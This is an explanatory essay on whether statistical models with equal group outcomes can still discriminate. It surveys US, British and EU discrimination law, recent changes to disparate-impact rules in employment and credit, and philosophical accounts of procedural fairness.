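Justice Powell pointed out in his dissent that the four employees had used group figures to show that the exam was discriminatory, but then objected when the state used group figures to show that the whole process was not. He argued that a worker who complains of an effect on a group cannot win when the group has done better than everyone else.

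*Teal* is a strong precedent against relying on totals alone, but the claim concerned the disparate impact of one step, not a hidden forbidden ground. Anyone who looked at the exam results could see the disparity. An employer who screens applicants with a biased model and then has managers restore the balance by hand would be in much the same position as the state.

A single model that produces equal rates is harder to challenge this way. Since 1991, Title VII has required workers to identify the particular practice that causes the impact, unless the parts of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, in which case a court may treat the process as one practice. A neural network that weighs 20 features at once may well count as one practice, and if it selects men and women at the same rate, it has no unequal effect by sex to challenge.

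### What a balanced workforce proves

In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), a disparate treatment case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a racially balanced workforce can show about an employer's motives. Furnco relined blast furnaces with firebrick. Its superintendent took no applications at the site and hired only bricklayers he knew or who had been recommended to him. Three Black bricklayers applied at the gate. Furnco never offered jobs to two of them, though both were fully qualified, and made the third an offer only much later.

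Black bricklayers worked 242 of the 1,819 days of labour on the job, or 13.3 per cent. The company had set a target of 16 per cent after earlier complaints. The 13.3 per cent was high compared with the minority share of bricklayers in the area, which was 5.7 per cent. It was not high compared with the Black share of the union's members, which was 13.7 per cent according to a later union study that the trial judge excluded.

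The Court assessed the claim in the stages set out in its earlier decision in *McDonnell Douglas*. A qualified applicant whom the employer rejected without explanation can create a presumption of discrimination. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason, which the applicant can try to show is a pretext. The Court held that the racial balance of the workforce was relevant to whether Furnco had intended to discriminate, but was not conclusive. If a court found a specific act of discrimination, the balance would be no defence.

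In *Furnco*, equal outcomes are evidence that other facts can outweigh, which is close to how Fleisher treats fairness metrics. But in *Furnco* they are evidence of what people intended. If a developer trained a model to produce equal rates, those rates would show that the developer wanted them, but not which features the developer was willing to use to get them.

### Groups and individuals

Los Angeles's water and power department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Men and women of the same age, salary and length of service received equal monthly pensions, but the women had to contribute 14.84 per cent more. The department's reason, which was true, was that women live longer on average and so their pensions cost more.

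In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer could not require women to contribute more than men to its pension fund because women live longer on average. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their working lives without getting the money back in retirement. The department replied that women as a class lost nothing, because their extra years of pension made up for their extra contributions. The Court answered that even if this defeated a claim about the effect on women as a class, it did not defeat the claim that the department had charged each woman more because of her sex. The ruling covered only unequal contributions to a pension fund run by an employer. An employer could still set aside equal sums for each employee and let retirees buy the best pension available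 on the open market.

*Manhart* rules out a defence that comes naturally to people who build models: that the protected attribute improves the prediction. In Hardt and colleagues' example, a profiling lender makes the most accurate predictions possible by adding a point for members of the group that repays more often. An employer who used sex in the same way would be doing what the department did in *Manhart*.

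In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to employers who treat both sexes equally badly. The decision covered three people who had lost their jobs for being gay or transgender. A Georgia county had dismissed one of them, Gerald Bostock, soon after he joined a gay softball league. The employers argued that they would have dismissed gay men and lesbians alike, so neither sex was worse off.

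The Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. It described an employer who fires a woman, Hannah, for not being feminine enough and a man, Bob, for not being masculine enough. This employer may treat men and women equally as groups, but it has discriminated against each of them. An employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries also discriminates, no matter how many men and women it employs.

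The gerrymandered model of Kearns and colleagues, which approves only Black men and white women, is a direct analogue. It satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex. If an employer deliberately used it for hiring, each of the 200 rejected applicants in the example would have got the job if only their race, or only their sex, had been different.

### Can software discriminate intentionally?

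The test in *Bostock* is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. An auditor who can query a model can run this test literally. The test would expose the split rule, which treats the two groups differently, but not the lookup rule, which checks the group and then treats everyone alike. To this extent, American law supports the view that testing behaviour is enough.

The test still requires judges to decide what to hold fixed. Bostock's employer wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, so that sexual orientation would stay the same. The Court compared him with a woman attracted to men. Both comparisons are possible, and they give opposite answers. Judges therefore face a version of Kohler-Hausmann's objection that nobody can change just a person's sex or race.

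Disparate treatment also requires intent, which software doesn't have, so the intent must come from the people who build or use it. They need not mean harm. The Los Angeles department intended to charge women more because they were women, and that was enough, even though it bore them no ill will. An employer who knowingly uses a model with separate weights for men and women intends to treat them differently in the same sense, even if the only aim is accuracy.

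Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs is not always a defence. The Court in *Bostock* imagined an application form with a box to tick if the applicant is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it violates Title VII without learning any applicant's race or religion. A lender does something very similar if it applies a different set of weights to postcodes beginning with 7, knowing that only members of one group live there.

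If a network learns to rely on postcode during ordinary training, and its owner does not know that postcode stands in for race, it is hard to find anyone who intended to treat applicants differently by race. The applicants could still bring an impact claim, but only if the model had an unequal effect.

Neither kind of claim clearly covers the hair-length rule. The woman with 12 years of experience whom it rejected for her short hair has no obvious impact claim, because the rule hires women and men at nearly equal rates. The usual treatment test doesn't help her either, because the rule would still reject her if she were a man with the same hair. Her best argument would be that the developers used everyone's sex during training to find features that would shift the hiring rates, and so chose to reward long hair because it indicates sex. None of the four cases settles whether that is enough.

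### Are separate pass marks lawful?

Lipton and colleagues preferred separate cutoffs for each group to disparate learning processes, but left legal questions aside. A 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits American employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The earlier decision in *Manhart* also suggested that such cutoffs were unlawful, since a man rejected with 12 years of experience when a woman would pass with 7 has lost the job because of his sex.

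Employers may still lower the pass mark for everyone. In *Teal* the state set it at 65, apparently because Black candidates had scored 6.7 points lower on average, and nobody challenged that adjustment. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had committed disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. The city would have needed strong evidence that keeping the results would expose it to a successful disparate-impact claim. The Court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups when designing it.

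That distinction gives developers some freedom to compare candidate models before anyone applies and choose one that predicts equally well but excludes fewer people from a disadvantaged group. It is much less clear how far the distinction protects a training method that uses sex to set the weights.

### The claim about credit law

The main federal law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Popoola and Sheppard, whose experiments compared models' reasoning about similar people from different groups, claim that different reasoning behind the same approval "constitutes disparate treatment" under this Act. Their example is a lender who judges men mainly by credit score and women mainly by employment history. They say the Act explicitly prohibits this even when approval rates are balanced.

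The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no explicit provision about balanced rates. It bars creditors from discriminating on the basis of race, sex and certain other attributes in "any aspect of a credit transaction", as quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Regulation B, the detailed rules that this federal agency writes under the Act, defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than other applicants. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter assess claims of discriminatory treatment in credit with a version of the *McDonnell Douglas* stages, but there is no official nationwide rule.

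The lender in the example would probably be breaking the law, because it has deliberately adopted different standards for men and women. Equal approval rates would not excuse it, just as treating men and women equally as groups did not excuse the employers in *Bostock*. But Popoola and Sheppard move from equal rates for groups to the same approval for two individuals, where the claim is much weaker.

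The two applicants who scored 68 and 52 under separate weights both cleared the pass mark of 50. If they get the same loan on the same terms, the second applicant has not obviously been treated less favourably, and would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a lawsuit. But if the second applicant had one more unit of debt, they would lose a loan that a member of the other group would have got, and would have a strong claim. An approved applicant might also have a strong claim if the lender charges more interest to anyone who scores below 60.

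The phrase "any aspect of a credit transaction" is the best support for Popoola and Sheppard's reading. Assessing an application is an aspect of the transaction, so a stricter formula could count as worse treatment even if it has not yet led to a denial. A regulator that objected to the lender's policy as a whole could make this argument more easily than a borrower who got the loan. But the regulator would have to show that the lender used different formulas, and a difference in feature attributions is not enough to show this.

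### Direct discrimination in Britain and Europe

British and European Union law similarly divide discrimination into direct and indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Unlike in American law, direct discrimination requires no intent. It generally cannot be justified, except in the case of age.

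The leading British example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay 75 pence while she swam free. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that it had directly discriminated against Mr James, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

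Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on this tradition in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). Most legal scholars had treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination, but the paper argues that some discriminate directly. It holds that a criterion can be so closely tied to a protected attribute that using it is direct discrimination, whatever anyone intended. The recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned in the 2010s is a plausible example. It had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges, a penalty that in practice falls only on women.

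The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because a company accused of indirect discrimination can try to justify its model as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Accurate predictions are normally no defence to direct discrimination. A network that learned a near-perfect proxy for sex could therefore be unlawful in Britain even if nobody knew about the proxy, whereas an American court would look for a person who intended the result.

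European law does not make every forbidden computation unlawful, though. The claimant must have received less favourable treatment, so someone whom the lookup rule approved would have no claim. Many women and many men have short hair, so the hair rule probably doesn't fit the pattern of *James*. Equal hiring rates would make indirect discrimination by sex difficult to establish. But separate pass marks for men and women would normally be direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

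### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains in Title VII, where Congress put it in 1991, but the order can change what federal agencies do. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about employers, moved to close those based only on disparate impact.

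Lending law changed more deeply. Since 1977, Regulation B had included an "effects test", under which a lender's neutral practice could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act because of its results. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that this test does not apply under the Act. Most of the about 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

The agency's main reason is the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes and, unlike Title VII, does not mention effects. Opponents replied that a 1976 Senate report explicitly referred to *Griggs*, and that intention is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency also worried that lenders afraid of impact claims would start considering protected attributes to avoid such claims. Opponents complained that it gave no examples of lenders doing so. A lender could do this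 with a model by using a disparate learning process, but that does not show how often lenders do.

The change may affect credit scores less than the opposition suggests, since *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully challenged them as having a disparate impact. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the rule leaves disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law in place, so mortgage applicants keep a federal claim that car loan applicants have lost. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

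The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, arguing that the Act permits impact claims, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the loser to appeal.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. In July 2024 the judge allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In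 May 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. The case is about unequal outcomes, so it won't decide how the law treats equal ones, but it does show that an outsider can allege a discriminatory effect much more easily than an intention to discriminate.

### When only the grounds are left

Where applicants can no longer bring disparate-impact claims, they have to prove on what grounds the lender decided. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says that, in practice, legal risk shifts from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document decisions. Lipton's distinction between what a model predicts and why it predicts it therefore affects who can win in court.

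The new rule still covers proxies, but neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if a lender intentionally uses them as proxies, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Querying the model could show that people from certain postcodes need higher incomes to qualify, but not why the lender included postcode. To show that, an applicant would need records, all held by the lender, of how the developers chose the features, what they knew about them and which alternatives they rejected.

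This may give lenders a reason not to check their models for stand-ins for race. A lender who finds that postcode is one and keeps using it creates evidence that an applicant could use against it, which it could have avoided by never checking. Under the effects test, not checking protected lenders much less, because unequal approval rates were enough to start a case.

In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the European Court of Justice made it easier for workers to challenge pay systems they cannot see into. It held that once a worker shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, an employer whose pay system is completely opaque must prove that the system does not discriminate. But the rule applies only after a worker has shown unequal pay, so it would not help someone who suspects that a model with equal outcomes is using forbidden grounds.

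## Is anyone wronged by an unfair procedure with fair outcomes?

An approved applicant may have no legal case against a lender who judged them by a stricter formula than other people. The lender may still have wronged them, since, according to premise 1 of Lipton's argument, whether a decision discriminates depends partly on its grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether such an applicant is wronged, partly because they disagree about what makes discrimination wrong.

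### Three kinds of procedure

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three ways a fair procedure can relate to a fair result. In perfect procedural justice, people know what the right result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if a group wants to share a cake equally, one person cuts it and takes the last slice. That person cuts equal slices because they want as much cake as possible. Anyone can check the procedure by measuring the slices.

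A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no rules of evidence always achieve it. Results are still the standard for judging the rules, although one correct verdict is weak evidence that they are good.

Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. No division of the money is right in advance, and any division that results from fair, voluntary bets is fair. Rawls adds that the players must actually have made the bets, because almost any division could have resulted from fair bets, and that possibility alone does not justify it. According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, a just procedure makes the results just in pure procedural justice, whereas in the cake and trial cases just results make the procedure just.

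Lending mostly resembles a criminal trial. If the aim is to lend to people who will repay, there is a right decision for each applicant, though no lender can always find it. This is a reason to judge a model by its results, but specifically by whether each individual got the right decision, since a court that convicted equal shares of men and women could still have convicted the wrong people.

Some decisions are closer to gambling. Suppose 20 equally reliable people apply for loans, ten from each of two groups, and the lender can afford only ten loans. No particular ten applicants ought to get them, so the lender might draw lots. A fair draw gives each group exactly five loans about 34 per cent of the time. A loan officer who lends to five friends from each group also produces an even split, but the other ten applicants can complain that they never had a chance. Rawls was writing about the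 main institutions of society, so his categories don't settle how to judge a lender. They do show that equal totals are not always the right standard, even for someone who judges procedures by results.

### Deciding for the right reasons

Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for people as persons. Respect here means giving someone's interests the same weight as other people's and treating them as an autonomous person who directs their own life. On this view, a manager who throws out a woman's application because he thinks women's careers matter less wrongs her, even if she gets a better job the next day.

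This still allows the use of statistics. In an earlier paper, *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argued that someone can generalise from other people's behaviour and still treat a person as an individual. For example, a lender could use other borrowers' records as long as it also gave proper weight to what the applicant had done.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that anyone making a high-stakes decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owes that person "duties of consideration". These duties govern both what the decision-maker believes about the person and how they act on it. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, which is a strong reason against using one. For example, a lender who cannot tell which facts led to a rejection may not know whether those facts had anything to do with repayment.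 The same is true of an approval, so an approved applicant could have the same complaint.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends focusing on outcomes instead, because the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. This is a strong objection to demanding explanations from a large neural network, but a weaker one against Grant and colleagues, since a lender that cannot explain its network could often use a simpler model.

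Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The release rate and the true and false positive rates are zero for every group, so demographic parity and equalised odds both hold. Yet each defendant can complain that the judge ignored their case, and some will serve unjustly long sentences. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Fazelpour and Lipton distinguish the injustice of treating a person worse than others from the injustice of denying a person what they are due, however others fare. They point out that almost all fairness metrics are comparative, so they miss the second kind.

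The example of the judge is a better argument against parity metrics than for premise 1. Some of the defendants should have got parole, so a critic who cares only about what each person receives can object to the judge for that reason alone. To separate the procedure from the outcomes, suppose instead that the judge tosses a coin for each of 20 defendants and happens to release exactly those who deserve it. If the judge owed each defendant proper consideration, the judge wronged all 20, including those who went free.

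The critic can reply that the judge took an unacceptable risk, since the chance of getting all 20 cases right was about one in a million. But this reply doesn't apply to a judge who decides on a bad ground that happens to be reliable. If a defendant may still complain about that judge, risk cannot fully explain why the procedure wrongs the defendant.

### What people think a decision may rest on

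Surveys suggest that many people do care about grounds. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, collects from defendants. Participants rated how fair it would be to use each when deciding on bail. Of the participants, 380 came from a sample chosen to resemble the population, and 196 were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers' answers were as follows, with neutral ratings left out:

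| Information about the defendant | Fair to use (%) | Unfair to use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95 | 3 |
| Own criminal history | 94 | 3 |
| Substance abuse | 68 | 24 |
| Stability of job and home | 62 | 29 |
| Personality | 46 | 44 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40 | 51 |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30 | 64 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26 | 67 |
| Social life and free time | 23 | 70 |
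| Education and behaviour at school | 21 | 71 |

None of the ten is a protected attribute, but most of the workers thought it was unfair to use five of them. The other sample ranked them similarly but agreed less.

The researchers also asked participants to rate each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether it was private and whether the defendant could change it. A simple model used these ratings to predict, with 87 to 88 per cent accuracy, whether a participant would call the information fair. The two properties most closely related to discrimination made no statistically significant contribution. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74 per cent of their answers. Participants disagreed mostly about facts, such as whether a bad neighbourhood causes someone to break bail, and much less about how such facts bear on fairness. This is evidence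 about opinions on one kind of decision, and the majority could be mistaken, but anyone who holds that the grounds for a decision never matter still has to explain why so many people think they do.

The same people may also care about effects. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers about nine features in ProPublica's COMPAS data. More workers accepted a feature if it would make predictions more accurate, and far fewer accepted it if it would cause more false predictions of reoffending for one group than for another. The drop was larger among very liberal workers than among very conservative ones.

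The researchers then defined the process fairness of a model as the share of people who consider all of its features fair. They trained 512 models, one for each possible subset of the nine features. Models with high process fairness had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants, apparently because the features people accepted carried little information about race. But these models were less accurate. The researchers also warn that training a model for equal error rates does not guarantee a fair process.

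By this measure, a model that uses no features has perfect process fairness, because there are no features to object to. Its error rates are also equal, because it gives everybody the same answer. The judge who denies parole to everyone would therefore pass both tests.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* raises the related objection that the measure depends only on which features a model receives, not on how it uses them. The lookup rule would score badly because it checks the applicant's group, although this never changes a decision.

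### If nobody is worse off

The main alternative is a harm-based account, which says, roughly, that discrimination is bad because, and to the extent that, it makes people worse off. Its best-known defender is Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who set it out in a 2006 article, "The Badness of Discrimination", and in the book *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), and who reviewed Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* in 2017. The applicant who scored 52 under the stricter formula still got the loan. If the terms were the same as everyone else's, the formula left this applicant no worse off, so on this account it did not wrong them, and the lookup rule wrongs nobody.

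The harm-based account still does not excuse every model with equal approval rates. Under the hair-length rule, some short-haired women lose jobs they would otherwise have got. Hiring less experienced women instead does not make up for that loss, just as it was no defence in *Manhart* that women as a class had lost nothing. The claim that nobody is wronged when outcomes are fair is plausible only if "outcomes" means what each person receives.

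*No Disrespect*, a critique of accounts like Eidelson's, raises three problems. Disrespect may be evidence of the discriminator's bad character rather than something that makes the act worse for the victim. Some disrespectful discrimination also seems no worse than the same treatment without disrespect. Finally, these accounts have trouble with people who do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Suppose a manager who despises women hires the best candidate, a woman, only because he has bet a colleague that she will fail. He has behaved badly, but it is less clear that she has a complaint about being hired. Eidelson's supporters can answer that she would have good reason to resent the bet if she found out. The two sides disagree largely about whether such resentment shows that he wronged her.

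It is also unclear how disrespect could apply to software. Eidelson locates the wrong in an attitude, and a model has no attitudes. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch 2026) describes scoring systems as "passionless machines" that lack the attitudes of sexists and racists. But the people who build and use models do have attitudes, and they can show disrespect without hostility by giving someone's interests too little weight. An employer who installs a hiring model without caring whom it rejects may disrespect the applicants. Another employer might test the same model thoroughly, miss the effect of hair length, and disrespect nobody. Because the models are identical, an auditor could distinguish the two employers only by investigating their conduct.

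In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, whatever the decision-maker's attitudes or intentions. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the harm on such an account lies in what an action communicates about a group's standing in society. An employer could therefore demean women by using a model that marks them down, even if nobody at the company thinks less of women.

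Hidden grounds are a difficult case for this account, because a weight that nobody has ever looked at may not communicate anything. Hellman could reply that an insult is still an insult even if its target never hears it. The hair rule is difficult for another reason, which is that short-haired people have no general history of low status, so rejecting them may be arbitrary without being demeaning. But an employer who penalises women for not looking feminine enough arguably does demean them.

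The textbook chapter similarly argues that one employer's refusal to hire left-handed people is irrational but does not necessarily raise the special concern that racial discrimination does. It would if left-handed people were losing opportunities everywhere. Hinsch also argues that a few biased employers are unfair to the people they reject, but that the specific wrong of discrimination comes from the combined effect of many such decisions. This matters for software because many employers can buy the same model. A short-haired woman rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but that won't help her if the other employers use the same rule.

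### Fairness as equal predictive value

Hinsch also proposes a definition of procedural fairness that does not depend on grounds in the ordinary sense. A human recruiter should consider things that contribute to good work, such as training and experience. Hinsch argues that a statistical model needs only features that help predict good work, whether or not they cause it, so even sex may count. What applicants can demand is that the model's predictions be reasonably reliable, and equally reliable for every demographic group:

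P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, A = b)

For a lender, the first line requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. The second requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have defaulted. An auditor could check both from outputs, group memberships and true results, without knowing anything about the decision procedure. So if Hinsch is right, procedural fairness is a property of outputs.

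Hinsch prefers these predictive values to the error rates in equalised odds because error rates group people by their true result, which the lender does not know when it decides. One objection is that an airline passenger who knows they are not carrying a bomb also knows that their risk of a false alarm is the false positive rate, whatever the security staff believe. Hinsch replies that the staff have no general duty to act on what passengers know about themselves. With loans and jobs, applicants are often as uncertain about the future as the people judging them.

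The hair rule fails Hinsch's test. About 15 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men met the employer's old standard, but the invented version of the rule hires 35 per cent of each. Even if it hired every woman who met the standard, they would make up only 15 of every 35 women hired, or 43 per cent. More than 54 per cent of the men hired would have met the standard, because the rule still favours experienced applicants and so does better than picking men at random.

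Even if every woman who met the standard were hired under the rule, only 15 of every 35 women hired, or 43 per cent, would have met it. Among the men hired, the share would be above 54 per cent, because the rule still favours experience and so selects qualified men more often than random choice would.

But the rule fails because it hires equal shares of two groups when one has more qualified members, not because it uses hair. Any rule that does this must fail the test, including the lottery and the separate pass marks. When the groups are equally qualified, a rule that uses hair can pass. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are qualified, and a rule that mixes experience with hair length hires 40 of each, including 30 who are qualified. In both groups, 75 per cent of the people it hires are qualified and 83 per cent of those it rejects are not. Ten qualified women and ten qualified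 men still lose jobs to less qualified people with longer hair. Hinsch's demand for reasonable reliability might rule this out, since a model without hair length would predict better, but Hinsch does not say how reliable a model must be.

The test can also fail a procedure that seems fair. Hedden's coin predictor ignored the rooms, yet its predictions of heads were correct 75 per cent of the time in one room and 60 per cent in the other. Hinsch calls equal predictive values an "indisputable" requirement and allows for small differences, but the difference of 15 percentage points between the rooms is not small.

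Hinsch holds that a model that passes is acceptable only if the burdens it imposes are also proportionate and fit a just distribution across society. A low credit score caused by frequent moves, for instance, may hurt a poor person much more than a well-paid professional. Hinsch treats these as questions of distributive justice, separate from whether the procedure is fair.

### How a gap arose and who should act

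Fazelpour and Lipton object more broadly that parity metrics omit most of what someone needs to know to act justly, including the history behind a disparity. In American higher education, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students despite discrimination against Asian Americans, while Black students are underrepresented because of discrimination against Black Americans. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and a metric that treats groups as interchangeable cannot distinguish them.

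The metric also doesn't show who is responsible for a gap in hiring. If sex affects people's education and education affects whether they get hired, the gap may be the fault of schools, the employer or both. The metric doesn't settle what this employer should do about it. It also doesn't show what a correction will do over time, since researchers usually test corrections by recalculating the same model's accuracy and fairness metrics.

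Fazelpour and Lipton trace these problems to a method that political philosophers call ideal theory, in which people describe a perfectly just world and then try to make the real one resemble it. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who warns that this can backfire. A just society might pay no attention to race, but a government that ignored race today would have to give up policies meant to repair past discrimination. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting from actual injustices and asking what caused them, who should correct them and what would work.

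Lipton put the point more bluntly in a 2020 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*. People in the field like to say that it has 72 definitions of fairness, but Lipton said, "We have zero." In Lipton's view, the field has 72 equations inspired by fairness, none of which contains the facts that decide whether an action is fair. Taken literally, "zero" is an exaggeration, because individual fairness and counterfactual fairness are formal definitions. Both, however, leave the hardest moral judgements to whoever applies them.

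In the interview, Lipton discusses university admissions and the certification of surgeons. He favours changing admissions decisions to make the student body more diverse. Using different standards to certify surgeons from different groups could harm the surgeons it was meant to help, because patients who knew about the standards might trust those surgeons less. Lipton says that two such problems can look identical from a technical perspective.

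This counts against a purely procedural test as much as against a purely statistical one. A university and a certification board could run the same code, with a separate pass mark for each group. An auditor who read every line would find no difference between the two programs, although one policy might be just and the other harmful.

The same is true of a lender who considers only income. Its code uses no forbidden ground, and income is relevant to repayment. But if employers have underpaid members of one group for years, the lender adds to that injustice each time it rejects one of them for earning too little. The textbook chapter calls this compounding injustice, and notes that avoiding it may require a decision-maker to accept less accurate predictions. Whether this lender should do so depends partly on why its applicants earn what they do, which an auditor won't find in the model's weights.
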